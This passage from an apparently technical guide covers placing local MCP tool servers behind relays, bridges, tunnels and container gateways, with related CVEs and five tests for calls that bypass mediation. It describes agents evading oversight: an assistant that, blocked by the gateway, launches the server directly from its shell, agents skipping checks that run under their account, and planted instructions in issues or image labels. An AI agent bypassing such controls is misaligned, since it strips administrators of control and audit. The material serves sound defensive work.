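A call from Dana's assistant now travels to the gateway and back to the same laptop. This adds some delay, and local tools stop working when Dana is offline. In return, a central gateway can log and refuse calls to servers that must run on the laptop. Dana could still bypass the gateway by starting the server directly, since its files and token are on the laptop.

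OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel uses a similar connection for a different purpose. Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, describes how it connects OpenAI's own products to servers on private machines:

1. ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, sends a tool call to an address that OpenAI hosts.
2. The service puts the call in a queue for this particular tunnel.
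3. A small open-source program called `tunnel-client`, running next to the private server, asks for work over outgoing HTTPS and collects the call.
4. The program passes the call to the server and returns the reply by the same route.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* guide lists a developer's own machine as one place the server can run. According to OpenAI's network requirements, the program passes calls either to an MCP server's address or to a stdio command. Daniel Vaughan's *Secure MCP Tunnel* (2026) describes a profile that uses a stdio command to start a local server for the issue tracker Jira.

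When `tunnel-client` runs a stdio command, the company's gateway sees no tool calls, because they cross the network inside an HTTPS connection to `api.openai.com` and `tunnel-client` then passes them to the server through a pipe. OpenAI controls who may use a tunnel, but enforcing a rule such as "no new issues in `payroll`" still requires a mediation point. An administrator can add one by giving `tunnel-client` the address of the company's gateway instead of a command, or by placing a relay in front of the command.

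Tunnels also complicate the inventory. A server that `tunnel-client` starts isn't a child process of any AI application, and its command is stored in a tunnel profile, so an inventory script should search for both `tunnel-client` processes and tunnel profiles. According to OpenAI's page for `tunnel-client`, a developer can also build it into a server, and the two then exchange messages in memory, without a port or stdio. A monitor that reads pipes would miss those calls.

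| Placement | Where the server runs | Files and token | Does the company's gateway see the calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge on the laptop | Laptop | Laptop | Only if the assistant calls the gateway and the gateway can reach the laptop |
| Gateway that starts the server | Gateway's machine or sandbox | Gateway's side | Yes |
| ContextForge's reverse proxy | Laptop | Laptop | Yes, for clients that use the gateway's address |
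| Secure MCP Tunnel | Laptop or private network | Next to the server | Only if the tunnel leads to the gateway |

Of these options, a gateway that starts the server is best for the issue-tracker server. The developer no longer holds the token, and once the company has revoked the old token, launching the server directly on a laptop is of little use. Tunnels are worth the extra trouble mainly for servers that must stay where they are.

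### New ways in

A stdio server has no network port, and the command that starts it is stored in one person's configuration file. A bridge to HTTP adds a port and may also add a shared service that starts commands, and an attacker can use either.

*Supergateway* listens on every network interface by default and requires no key, so anybody who can reach the port can call the server's tools. If the laptop is on a hotel network, that could include other guests. In the example, they could file issues with Dana's token without learning it.

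agentgateway's sample configuration has a different gap. It allows any website to read the gateway's responses from a browser and contains no authentication rule. A page that Dana visits might then call tools through port 3000 without the DNS trick that such an attack normally needs, unless the browser blocks access to local addresses. The sample is suitable for a quick trial but shouldn't go into use as it is.

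If a service starts commands from a list of servers, anyone who can edit that list can run programs on the gateway's machine. For example, they could add an entry that uses `node` to run their own script. Without a sandbox, that script may be able to read every other server's token. An administrator might easily treat "add a tool server" as a minor permission, because every developer already has it on their laptop.

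The debugging tool MCP Inspector once had both weaknesses. It consists of a web page and a helper program that listens on a local port and starts stdio servers on request. Before version 0.14.1, a hostile website could reach that port through the developer's browser and make the helper run any command. *MCP Tunnels* (inerciatech, 2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2025-49596. The fixed version requires a secret token for each session and checks where requests come from. Either measure would probably have stopped most such attacks, but a service that starts programs should have both.

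### Safe defaults

If the gateway and the bridge run on the same machine, a *Supergateway* configuration for the issue tracker could look like this:

```json
{
  "host": "127.0.0.1",
  "port": 8000,
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/issue-server/index.js"],
      "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "${TRACKER_TOKEN}" },
      "outputTransport": "streamableHttp",
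      "apiKey": "${BRIDGE_KEY}",
      "tools": ["search_issues", "create_issue"]
    }
  }
}
```

Only programs on the same machine can connect, and they need the key, which the gateway holds. The list of tools keeps `delete_issue` unavailable even if the gateway's policy contains a mistake. Both secrets come from the environment, so the file contains neither. The bridge uses `command` and `args` to start the server without a shell, so special characters in an argument have no effect.

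All users share one tracker token here, which is acceptable if everyone may see the same projects. Otherwise, the company needs a bridge or gateway that inserts each user's own token.

Several other settings are sensible for any product:

- If the gateway runs on another machine, the bridge should listen on one private address, use HTTPS and accept connections only from the gateway.
- The bridge should reject unexpected `Origin` values, and no configuration should allow all websites.
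- Only administrators should be able to change commands, and no request from a client should be able to supply one.
- Commands should name an exact package version, which `npx -y @example/notes-server` does not.
- Tokens belong in environment variables or a secret store. TrueFoundry warns against putting them in arguments, which can appear in process listings.
- The bridge should run under its own account without administrator rights, and each user's server processes should be unable to read another user's files.
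- It should limit the size of messages and the number of processes per user, and stop processes that have been idle for some time.

HTTP gives the bridge no reliable sign that Dana has closed the assistant, so the bridge has to rely on an idle limit. If the limit is too short, an older server loses its session while Dana is at lunch, but a limit that is too long may leave hundreds of processes in memory overnight, each with a working token. An hour is a reasonable starting point for servers that keep state. Stateless servers can stop after a minute or two because the next call will start them again.

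## Running stdio servers in containers that the gateway starts

A relay or bridge decides which calls reach a stdio server, but it has little control over what the server does afterwards. Suppose the policy permits `create_issue` for the project `web`, and somebody has added malicious code to the server. The server files the issue but also reads Dana's private keys and sends them to attacker.example. No rule about tool names or arguments would prevent this, because the call itself was legitimate.

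A container can prevent it. A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate file tree, process list and network connection instead of the machine's. The files come from an image, an archive containing the program and whatever it needs to run. A gateway that starts each server in a container chooses these conditions before the server's code runs, and the server can't normally change them from inside.

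### What the gateway controls by starting the server

| The gateway sets | Effect on the issue-tracker server |
|---|---|
| Image and start command | It runs the version that the company approved |
| Standard input and output | It receives only the calls that the gateway passes on |
| Files | It can't open Dana's home directory unless the gateway attaches it |
| Network | It can reach only the tracker, if the gateway restricts its connections |
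| Secrets | It gets `TRACKER_TOKEN` but no other server's token |
| Processor and memory | It can't use up the whole machine |

A gateway can check calls to a containerized stdio server only if it starts the container and holds the other end of its pipes. Docker, in *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025), shows a configuration entry that starts a server with `docker run` instead of `npx`, and calls this "only half the story". With such an entry, the developer still chooses the container's options, and a wrong one can expose data. The assistant also still writes its calls straight to the server's standard input, so no program checks them.

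### Docker's MCP Gateway

Docker's open-source MCP Gateway comes with Docker Desktop, the company's application for running containers on a laptop, and can also run without it. It groups servers into profiles, and each client connects to one profile. For a profile named `web-team`, the entry in the assistant's configuration file would be:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "docker-gateway": {
      "command": "docker",
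      "args": ["mcp", "gateway", "run", "--profile", "web-team"]
    }
  }
}
```

By default, the client uses a start command, with no network address, to run Docker's gateway as a child process. The two communicate over stdio, so these calls don't pass through a network gateway elsewhere in the company. An administrator can instead run Docker's gateway as an HTTP service for several clients with `--port 8080 --transport streaming` (Docker, 2026).

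#### One call from start to finish

When Dana's assistant calls `create_issue`, the call takes this route, according to Docker's *MCP Gateway* page:

1. The assistant sends the call to the gateway.
2. The gateway works out which server offers the tool and starts that server's container if it isn't running.
3. The gateway supplies the credentials and applies the security restrictions.
4. It forwards the call to the server, which files the issue.
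5. The reply returns through the gateway to the assistant.

Steps 2 and 3 seem to be a single step in practice. Collabnix, a site with Docker tutorials, reproduces a gateway log in which the credentials and restrictions are options of the start command. With the example's values filled in and some labels left out, that command would be:

```
docker run --rm -i --init --security-opt no-new-privileges \
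  --cpus 1 --memory 2Gb --pull never --network bridge \
  -l docker-mcp=true -e TRACKER_TOKEN \
  registry.example.com/issue-server:1.4.2
```

`-i` keeps the server's standard input open so the gateway can send it lines of JSON, as any stdio client would. `no-new-privileges` prevents a program in the container from gaining more rights than it started with. `-e TRACKER_TOKEN` names the variable without its value, which keeps the token out of process listings.

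For the inventory, `docker ps --filter label=docker-mcp=true` lists running servers that a search of the assistant's child processes would miss.

`--rm` deletes the container when the server exits. The gateway's `--long-lived` option keeps containers until the gateway stops, and Docker recommends it for servers that hold state. A browser server would probably need it, since deleting the container closes any open page.

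#### Secrets

The gateway reads secrets from Docker Desktop's store by default, or from a file. A Docker engineer said in an interview that the gateway makes each secret available only in the container that needs it. According to Docker's *Securing MCP Servers*, a containerized server also receives none of the user's environment variables unless someone configures them. A server that runs directly on the machine can often read all of them, including tokens for unrelated services.

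This protects the tracker token from other servers but not from Dana. Anyone allowed to use Docker on a machine can read a container's environment variables with `docker inspect`. If Dana shouldn't have the token, the gateway must run on a machine she doesn't control.

Docker sells an Enterprise Gateway for that purpose. According to Docker's product page, it runs in the customer's cloud account or on a network without internet access, signs users in through the customer's identity provider, evaluates a policy for each call, and records the user and the rule that applied (Docker).

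#### Checks before and after each call

Docker's gateway can apply several checks to the messages themselves:

- An administrator can choose which tools each profile offers. The README's own example enables `github.create_issue` and disables a search tool.
- The gateway scans arguments and results for text that looks like a password or key, and blocks the call if it finds any. This is on by default.
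- It logs tool calls, also by default.
- It can run additional programs, called interceptors, before or after a call.

The rule about `payroll` needs an interceptor, because the list of tools can only include or omit `create_issue`. The company would have to write the interceptor as a program that reads the project from the arguments and refuses the call if the project isn't `web`. As with a relay, the company should also test that calls are refused if the interceptor crashes.

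The gateway scans both calls and replies for secrets, but blocking a reply doesn't undo the call. If Dana's assistant pastes an access key from an error log into a new issue, the gateway can block the call before the server receives it. If the key appears only in the server's reply, the issue already exists when the gateway blocks the reply. The assistant may then see an error and file the issue again.

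#### Verifying the image

Docker builds and signs the images in the `mcp/` section of its catalog and includes a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each image (Docker). The signature lets the gateway detect an image that somebody else built or altered. Docker also records the exact source commit in each image's metadata, so a reviewer can compare the running server with its public code. A valid signature shows that the code is what Docker packaged, but that code could still be harmful.

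It is less clear when the gateway checks signatures. The Docker engineer said the gateway verifies them whenever it fetches or runs a server, but the gateway's option list gives no default for `--verify-signatures`, while it shows `true` for secret scanning and logging. An administrator should therefore set the option explicitly and test it with an image that should fail verification.

Docker's signatures don't cover the company's own issue-tracker image. The company can sign that image itself, or at least refer to it by its digest, a hash of the contents. Someone with access to the registry can point the tag `1.4.2` at different contents, but a digest always identifies the same image.

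#### Processor and memory limits

By default, each server may use at most one processor core and 2 GB of memory, according to both Docker's current documentation and the gateway's option list. The `--cpus` and `--memory` options change these limits. *Securing MCP Servers* mentions half a core and 256 MB, but only as an example of limits that would make a hidden bitcoin miner unprofitable.

For the six servers in the earlier example, the ceiling is 6 × 1 = 6 cores and 6 × 2 GB = 12 GB:

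| Setup | Containers | Processor ceiling | Memory ceiling | Estimated memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six servers, default limits | 6 | 6 cores | 12 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Six servers, half a core and 256 MB each | 6 | 3 cores | 1.5 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 40 users, three shared and three personal servers | 123 | 123 cores | 246 GB | 12.3 GB |

The last column uses the earlier assumption of 100 MB per server. Docker doesn't reserve the full memory limit in advance, so a laptop with 16 GB can run the six servers as long as they don't all approach that limit at once. A central machine for 40 users could run out of memory long before every container reached its limit, so its administrator should lower the default. The limit applies to each container, and Docker notes that some tools run in their own containers, which would raise the totals.

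A server that reaches its processor limit slows down. If it exceeds its memory limit, the kernel usually kills it, possibly during a call. A limit of 256 MB may be enough for the issue tracker but would probably break a server that controls a browser.

### GitHub's MCP Gateway Specification

Docker designed its gateway mainly for developers at their desks. GitHub's gateway serves GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents as automated jobs on a code repository. Nobody is present to approve a call or fix a configuration while a job is running. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft that had reached version 1.14.0 by May 2026, describes what such a gateway has to do, and GitHub publishes an implementation, *MCP Gateway* (2026).

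Under the specification, every stdio server must run in a container. The configuration format has no `command` field, so nobody can tell the gateway to run `node /opt/issue-server/index.js` directly. GitHub gives four reasons:

- Containers isolate processes and provide security boundaries.
- They make the server's environment reproducible.
- Images have versions and include the server's dependencies.
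- The server behaves consistently on different machines.

Only the first of these is about control. The others depend on how somebody builds the image. One of the specification's examples runs `npx -y @microsoft/markitdown` inside the general-purpose image `node:lts-alpine`. The command downloads the server when the container starts, and neither the image nor the package has a fixed version. The container still isolates the server, but the code inside may differ from one day to the next.

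#### The configuration before and after

For a direct launch, the assistant's entry for the server was:

```json
"issues": { "command": "node", "args": ["/opt/issue-server/index.js"],
            "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "example-token-123" } }
```

To use GitHub's gateway, somebody first has to build an image. For a simple Node.js server, a build file of a few lines may be enough:

```dockerfile
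FROM node:24-slim
WORKDIR /app
COPY . .
RUN npm ci --omit=dev
USER node
ENTRYPOINT ["node", "index.js"]
```

The line `USER node` makes the server run under an ordinary account inside the container instead of as root. The gateway then reads this configuration from its standard input:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "container": "registry.example.com/issue-server:1.4.2",
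      "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "${TRACKER_TOKEN}" },
      "tools": ["search_issues", "create_issue"]
    }
  },
  "gateway": {
    "port": 8080,
    "domain": "localhost",
    "apiKey": "${MCP_GATEWAY_API_KEY}"
  }
}
```

The gateway takes both secrets from its own environment. If one is missing, it must stop with an error. Once it is ready, it writes a new configuration for the client to its standard output:

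```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "http://localhost:8080/mcp/issues",
      "headers": { "Authorization": "example-gateway-key" },
      "tools": ["search_issues", "create_issue"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent's configuration now contains only the gateway's address and a key for it. It has no start command to copy and no tracker token. If the agent can read this file but not the original configuration, it has no obvious way to launch the server directly.

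The `tools` list needs testing because the gateway may not enforce it. GitHub describes the list as a filter that the gateway passes on to the agent's configuration. The specification doesn't explicitly require the gateway to refuse calls to tools that aren't on the list, and none of its compliance tests covers this. If only the client applies the list, a program that holds the key could still call `delete_issue`. An administrator can check by sending that call straight to the gateway's address.

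#### From the first request to shutdown

The gateway starts the issue-tracker container when the first request for it arrives. It then translates between HTTP and the container's pipes, as a bridge does, and keeps the container for later requests. By default, the container has 30 seconds to start and a tool call has 60 seconds to finish. Downloading a large image could use up the 30 seconds, so the job should fetch its images beforehand.

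After a timeout, the gateway returns an error, but the server may still file the issue. A retry could then create a duplicate, as it could after a lost HTTP connection.

The draft is inconsistent about servers that fail to start. It requires the gateway to exit without opening its port if any configured server can't start, but it also requires the gateway to wait for a request before starting a container. Unless the implementation tries starting each server in advance, a faulty image may go unnoticed until an agent needs it partway through a job.

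When the job ends, a request to `/close` makes the gateway reject new calls, finish those in progress and stop every container. The gateway kills any container still running ten seconds after it was told to stop. This prevents the leftover processes that are common with package runners.

#### What the configuration can't express

A server's entry has no field for allowed network destinations. The specification lists separate network namespaces among the benefits of containers, but a namespace only gives the container its own network connection and doesn't stop the server from contacting attacker.example. The job needs an outgoing filter to block that traffic, and somebody has to check that the filter covers the servers' containers. GitHub's firewall for Copilot cloud agent, for example, doesn't cover MCP servers.

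Policies also have no rule for arguments, so they can't distinguish `web` from `payroll`. The gateway can export traces that contain the server, method, tool name and status code, but the specification doesn't require traces to include the arguments. An investigator might learn that an agent called `create_issue` without learning which project it used.

GitHub has added one detailed policy for filtering results from its own GitHub server. The gateway gives each issue, pull request or commit an integrity level based on who wrote it and whether the repository has merged it. It removes anything below a chosen level before the agent sees the response. For example, an issue from a stranger would not reach an agent whose minimum level is `approved`, so instructions planted in that issue couldn't mislead the agent. A maintainer can add one label to let a particular issue through, or another to withhold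 it.

### Choosing files and network access for each server

A container gets access to the machine's files through mounts. In GitHub's format, each mount names a folder on the machine, its location in the container and a mode, which is `ro` for read-only or `rw` for writable:

```json
"mounts": ["/home/dana/web-app:/home/dana/web-app:ro"]
```

Using the same path on the host and in the container avoids a common failure. If the project were at `/data` in the container, the assistant would request `/home/dana/web-app/README.md` and get an error that the file doesn't exist.

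In *Securing MCP Servers*, Docker estimates that 90% of servers don't need the user's files, that 90% need to contact only one service, and that 99% of file servers need no network at all. These look like rough guesses, but they are sensible starting points:

| Server | Mounts | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | None | The tracker's host, port 443 |
| Search in project files | Project folder, read-only | Off |
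| Code formatter | Project folder, writable | Off |
| Public documentation search | None | The documentation host |

#### Read-only or writable

A read-only mount keeps a server from changing or deleting the files in a folder, but the server can still read all of them, including passwords in a forgotten `.env` file. The mount should therefore cover one project, not the whole home directory.

A writable mount of a code repository may let the server run code outside the container. Git runs scripts from `.git/hooks` on certain actions, so a malicious formatter could write a script there that would run with all of Dana's rights at her next commit. The server could also add an entry to the project's `.mcp.json` file, and an assistant that trusts the project might then launch another server directly. Mounting only the source folder as writable, without `.git` and the configuration files, removes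 the most obvious routes. Dana should still review the changes before she builds or runs the code.

MCP lets a server's author mark a tool as read-only. Docker's gateway uses this annotation to decide how to mount the files, so a tool marked read-only can't write to them even if its code tries to. But a malicious author can leave the annotation off a tool that doesn't need to write, so an administrator should choose the mount mode independently.

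#### Network off, open or on an allowlist

Turning the network off is the strongest setting and suits any server that works only on local files. The issue-tracker server needs to connect only to the tracker. An allowlist containing only the tracker would stop the malicious code from the start of this section from reaching attacker.example.

Docker's gateway doesn't seem to impose such a list by default. The start command in Collabnix's log uses `--network bridge`, Docker's ordinary network, which allows outgoing connections. The `--block-network` option is meant to stop tools from reaching forbidden destinations. Docker's list of options shows no default for it, so an administrator should turn it on and test it with a forbidden address.

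ToolHive, another program that runs tool servers in containers, sends their traffic through an HTTP proxy by default (Stacklok). The administrator can allow every destination or only selected hosts and ports. A server that uses a database protocol instead of HTTP would presumably need a different arrangement.

An allowlist would not stop the malicious tracker server from putting stolen text into a new issue, because the tracker is a permitted destination. But the server would have little to steal, since its container has no files and only one token.

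Data can also pass from one container to another through the model. The file server has no network access, but it returns a file's contents to the assistant. A planted instruction could then cause the model to create an issue containing that text. Both servers would stay within their limits, so only a check on the `create_issue` call, or a developer who reads the call before approving it, could stop this.

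#### One container for each server

Servers that share a container can often read one another's files and environment variables. If the notes and issue-tracker servers ran in the same container under the same account, the notes server could read `TRACKER_TOKEN` from the issue-tracker process. GitHub's specification therefore requires a separate container for each server and prohibits communication between them.

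Running each server in its own container also keeps file permissions separate, because each mount applies to only one container. In Windows' contained session, by contrast, a folder that Dana approves for one server becomes available to all the servers of the same AI application.

The specification doesn't require a container for each user, because its gateway normally serves a single job. On a shared gateway, two users of the same container would share its token and state, as they would with a shared process behind a bridge.

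### Servers that fit badly in a container

Unlike a central gateway, a container on Dana's laptop can let a server edit her uncommitted files through a mount. But some other local servers need access that a container normally blocks.

Glama's *Add dockerArgs field to catalog schema* reproduces a proposal by the author of a browser server, who wanted Docker's catalog to accept arbitrary container options. It lists servers that need the machine's own network, a graphics processor, the sound card or additional privileges. With such options the servers would start, but each option gives back part of the isolation:

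| Server | What it needs | What a malicious version could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the Chrome window on the laptop | The laptop's own network | Contact databases and test services that listen only on the laptop |
| Uses Dana's browser profile | The profile folder | Copy her session cookies and act as her on websites |
| Controls desktop applications | The screen and keyboard | Read other windows or type commands into a terminal |
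| Builds software with the local toolchain | Compilers, package caches and credentials | Alter tools that Dana later runs herself |
| Debugs running programs | Their processes and a debugging privilege | Read passwords from their memory |
| Starts containers | Docker's control socket | Start a container with the whole disk attached |

Some servers can't run this way. Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a server that calls Apple's build tools won't find them there.

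The company can often change what the server uses instead of widening its access. A browser server can run a fresh browser inside its container and sign in with a test account. A build server can have its compilers in the image if the project builds on Linux. If the task requires Dana's own desktop or browser profile, a container that allows this access may protect very little. It is then more honest to run the server outside a container, behind a relay, and to allow this only for servers whose code the company trusts.

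### A flaw in the gateway that starts the containers

In June 2026, Docker published a fix for CVE-2026-55887, a vulnerability in its gateway. Images can carry labels, text that normally describes their contents. The gateway accepted settings from one of these labels for how to start the container. An attacker could therefore build a malicious image that gave its container access to the machine's files and ran code on the machine as root, the account with full rights.

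According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), the vulnerability affects Docker MCP Gateway from version 0.21.0 onward and is fixed in version 0.42.2. GitLab rates its severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Docker's advisory, which CERT-Renater reproduces in *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), gives a score of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, which is also high.

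According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), the victim had to refer to the malicious image for the attack to work. Docker's advisory adds a second route, through a catalog that includes information from such an image. But it is normal for developers to try unfamiliar tool servers, and the container is supposed to make that safe.

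The container's restrictions didn't help, because the attacker changed them before the container existed. `no-new-privileges` stops a program inside the container from gaining rights, but this program started with them. For an untrusted image, using the vulnerable gateway was more dangerous than using no gateway, because a malicious server could run as root, whereas one that Dana launched directly would have run with Dana's rights.

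With the fix, the gateway takes only descriptive information from the label. In any gateway of this kind, the server's author may describe the server, but the administrator should decide what it can access. The proposed `dockerArgs` field would need the same care, because otherwise whoever wrote a catalog entry could choose the container's mounts and privileges.

#### The mediation point as a target

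Docker's gateway had earlier flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes how a malicious website or advertisement could call the tools behind the gateway when the gateway ran in one of its HTTP modes. The flaw did not affect the default stdio mode. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw, since fixed, that let Docker's AI assistant follow instructions in an image's labels and run tools through the gateway.

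A gateway that starts containers is an attractive target because of the access it needs. In Collabnix's example, the gateway runs in a container and has access to Docker's control socket. On an ordinary Linux installation, a program with that socket can start a container with the entire disk attached, which amounts to root access. The gateway also handles every server's token and all the arguments and results. An attacker who takes it over may get all the tokens, rather than the one held by a well-isolated tool server, and can also switch off the checks.

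Anderson's requirements of tamper resistance and small size therefore matter more here than for a simple relay. A company can limit what an attacker gains from the gateway in several ways:

- Update the gateway promptly, including the copy that comes with Docker Desktop. Version 0.41.0, from March 2026, is among the vulnerable ones.
- Accept images only from a registry that the company controls, and refer to them by digest.
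- Let only administrators change images, mounts and network rules.
- Run a shared gateway on its own virtual machine, away from developers' files and other services.
- Where the servers allow it, use Docker's rootless mode, in which the container software runs under an ordinary account. A similar flaw would then give an attacker that account's rights instead of root's.
- Give each server a token with as few permissions as possible. If assistants never delete issues, the tracker token shouldn't allow deletion either, so that the restriction still holds if somebody takes over the gateway.

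## Testing that no call goes around the mediation point

Installing a relay, bridge or container gateway adds a checked route to a tool server but leaves the old, direct one in place. After the company puts its issue tracker behind a gateway, Dana's laptop may still contain the server program, a configuration entry that starts it, and the token it uses to sign in. An application that reads that entry will launch the server directly, and nothing in the gateway's log will look wrong.

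Old entries are easy to overlook because a second assistant may have its own copy, or a project file in a code repository may still contain one.

The agent can also start the server itself, because it often runs under the developer's own account. A coding assistant with a shell can run any program and read any file that Dana can. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, warn that an agent may respond to a blocked operation by trying another path. If the gateway refuses `create_issue`, an assistant just trying to finish its task might find the server's folder and run the program.

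Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that safety checks commonly run under the same account as the agent, and that if the agent controls the application, the operating system doesn't stop it from skipping them. A relay is at least a separate process, but an agent under Dana's account can usually stop it or edit the line that names it.

Son built an experimental operating system whose kernel checks tool calls, and he first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system were mediated. He withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, some of them unmediated. Of these, 43 went through the check and 10 didn't need one, but six, including the system calls `fetch` and `send_msg`, reached resources unchecked.

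A company can check its own routes with the five tests below. It should run them first on a spare laptop with the developers' standard setup, then on a sample of the laptops developers use.

### Test 1: follow a marked call

The administrator asks the assistant to search the issue tracker for a unique string, such as `probe-20261007-dana-01`. The search changes nothing and should find no issues. The mediation log should contain one entry with this string, the right user and tool, and the decision to allow the call.

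The assistant's transcript helps explain a missing entry:

| Marker in the transcript's tool calls | Marker in the mediation log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The call took the intended route |
| Yes | No | The call went around the mediation point, or the log lost or delayed the entry |
| No | No | The model answered without calling the tool |
| No | Yes | The transcript is incomplete, so its counts are unreliable |

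Some gateways don't log arguments, so the administrator has to match the call by user, tool and time. The test is best run when nobody else is using the server.

A successful test covers only one combination of application, server and user account. The administrator should repeat the test for every application and server in the inventory, and from inside a few project folders, because a project file can change which server the assistant starts.

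### Test 2: stop the mediation point

Next, the administrator stops the mediation point, restarts the assistant and calls a tool on each server. Every call should fail. If a tool still works, the assistant can reach it without the mediation point, even if the tool passed the first test.

How to stop the mediation point depends on its type:

- **Relay:** Killing the process isn't enough, because the client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly. The administrator can remove the permission to execute the relay program for the duration of the test.
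- **Bridge or gateway:** Stopping the service is enough, provided that no second copy takes over.
- **Policy service:** If the relay or gateway queries a separate service, that service needs its own test. Calls should fail when it is unreachable, or once any locally stored policy has expired.

If calls get through in the last of these tests, the mediation point fails open, meaning it permits calls it can't check. Errico and co-authors advise companies to decide explicitly between failing open and failing closed. The coding assistant Amp fails closed. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, a machine that can't reach the company's list of approved servers blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start.

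The assistant may still give a useful answer when the issue tracker tool is unavailable. It might query the vendor's API from its shell, for example, so the administrator should check the transcript to see which tool produced the answer. Built-in tools for shell commands and file editing will keep working during the test because they don't use MCP. This isn't a fault in the mediation point, but it shows what an agent can do without going through it.

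### Test 3: launch the server directly

The administrator now starts the issue-tracker server with its original command, under the agent's account. A debugging client such as MCP Inspector can start the server this way and then call `search_issues`.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The program is missing, or the account may not run it | This direct launch fails |
| The server lists its tools, but the tracker rejects the search | The server lacks a credential, which is an acceptable result |
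| The search returns issues | Direct launch works, and a usable credential is within the agent's reach |

The test has to include a call that needs the tracker. Many servers start and list their tools without a valid token, so the tool list alone doesn't show whether the test succeeded.

If the server is a public package, the agent may be able to download a missing program again, so the protection comes mainly from the missing credential. If the search succeeds, the token may have come from the login environment, a forgotten `.env` file, the system's password store or a sign-in that the server saved earlier. The administrator should repeat the test from the assistant's own shell, which may have different environment variables from an ordinary terminal.

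### Test 4: add a server that nobody approved

For the fourth test, the administrator adds a harmless new local server to the assistant's configuration. Ideally, the assistant won't start it. If the company can't enforce that, the server should at least appear in its next inventory. If neither happens, a developer can add an unmediated server without the company finding out.

Anthropic documents two such checks for Claude Code, its coding assistant. They apply where a company has deployed a fixed set of servers in a file named `managed-mcp.json`:

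1. `claude mcp list` should show only servers that the company provides. If the user's own servers still appear, the application isn't reading the file.
2. `claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp` should fail with a message that the company's configuration "has exclusive control over MCP servers". The address doesn't have to lead to a real server.

The second check adds a remote server, so the company should repeat it with a local command. It should also try several variations, because products differ in what they compare:

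| What to add | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| An unapproved server under an approved server's name | The rule matches only names |
| An approved package in a different version | The rule ignores versions |
| An approved command with different environment variables | The rule ignores the `env` block |
| An entry in a project file or plugin | The rule covers only the user's own file |
| The same server in another AI application | The rule covers only one application |

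Server names are the weakest basis for a rule because the person who writes the entry chooses them. GitHub acknowledges that its private-registry enforcement matches only names or IDs, and that people can bypass it by editing configuration files. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes newer allowlists that can match a local server by its exact command and arguments. For Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* recommends command or URL rules over name rules.

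Matching the exact command doesn't fully determine what runs. Anthropic's command rules don't compare the `env` block, and some environment variables change what `node` loads at startup. Amp approves a package by name and type, regardless of version. A company that relies on either needs another way to set the environment variables or package version, such as an entry it writes itself or a package registry it controls.

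The test should also show whether a rule blocks a server or only warns about it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check inside the AI application that records every decision to admit a server. The open version warns about a server that fails the check but still allows it, while the stricter version refuses it. Both versions assume that the application is trustworthy, and a developer who can install a different application can avoid the check.

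### Test 5: reconcile the counts

The first four tests check routes that the administrator thought of. Reconciliation can find other routes by comparing the calls clients made with the calls the mediation point logged.

The first number can come from client transcripts. Claude Code can also export events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs and measurements. According to Anthropic, setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds MCP server and tool names to those events, so an administrator can count calls centrally without reading every conversation.

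The two sources have to cover the same period and the same kind of event. Suppose a team's transcripts for one week contain 436 proposed MCP calls. Clients never sent the 24 that developers declined, which leaves 412. The gateway log has 401 entries, but 4 are repeats that clients sent after losing a connection, which leaves 397.

Sorting the calls by server narrows the search:

| Server | Client transcripts | Gateway log | Missing |
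|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | 187 | 172 | 15 |
| Documentation search | 143 | 143 | 0 |
| Notes | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Total | 412 | 397 | 15 |

The administrator then matches individual calls by user, tool, arguments and time. All 15 missing calls come from Lee's laptop, in conversations Lee opened in one old repository. The repository's `.mcp.json` file still contains the original entry for the issue tracker, including a working token. Whenever Lee worked there, the assistant used that entry instead of the one for the gateway.

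Test 3 missed this because the test laptop had no copy of the repository. Of the 15 calls, 11 were searches and 4 were to `create_issue`. The tracker's audit log lists four new issues under the old token, including one in `payroll` that the gateway would have blocked.

The administrator should revoke the token first, since other copies of the file may exist. The administrator should then delete the entry from every branch of the repository and search other repositories for the same command. Repeating tests 1 and 3 in the same project folder on Lee's laptop then confirms the repair.

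The gateway logged 397 of 412 calls (96.4%), and one of the calls it missed filed a forbidden issue. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for a proxy that enforces signed permissions, treats any such gap as a defect and sets a target of 100%. It proposes measuring coverage while restarting the proxy and interrupting its decision service, but Racioppi has not yet published results.

Racioppi's measure starts from the calls that the servers behind the proxy received. A company can similarly start from the tracker's audit log, which also includes actions by agents that keep no transcript. The comparison works best for actions such as creating an issue, because a single search may cause several requests to the tracker.

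#### What matching counts don't prove

The administrator needs to match individual calls because equal totals don't prove that every call went through the gateway. Even if both sources had shown 412 calls, fifteen missing calls could have been offset by fifteen unexplained extra entries.

A call can also be missing from both sources. A developer's own agent may keep no transcript, and an assistant that starts a server from its shell leaves a shell command in the transcript instead of an MCP call. Someone who wants to hide a call may be able to edit a transcript stored under their own account. On Linux, kernel-level records can serve as a third source for comparison, though they also have limits.

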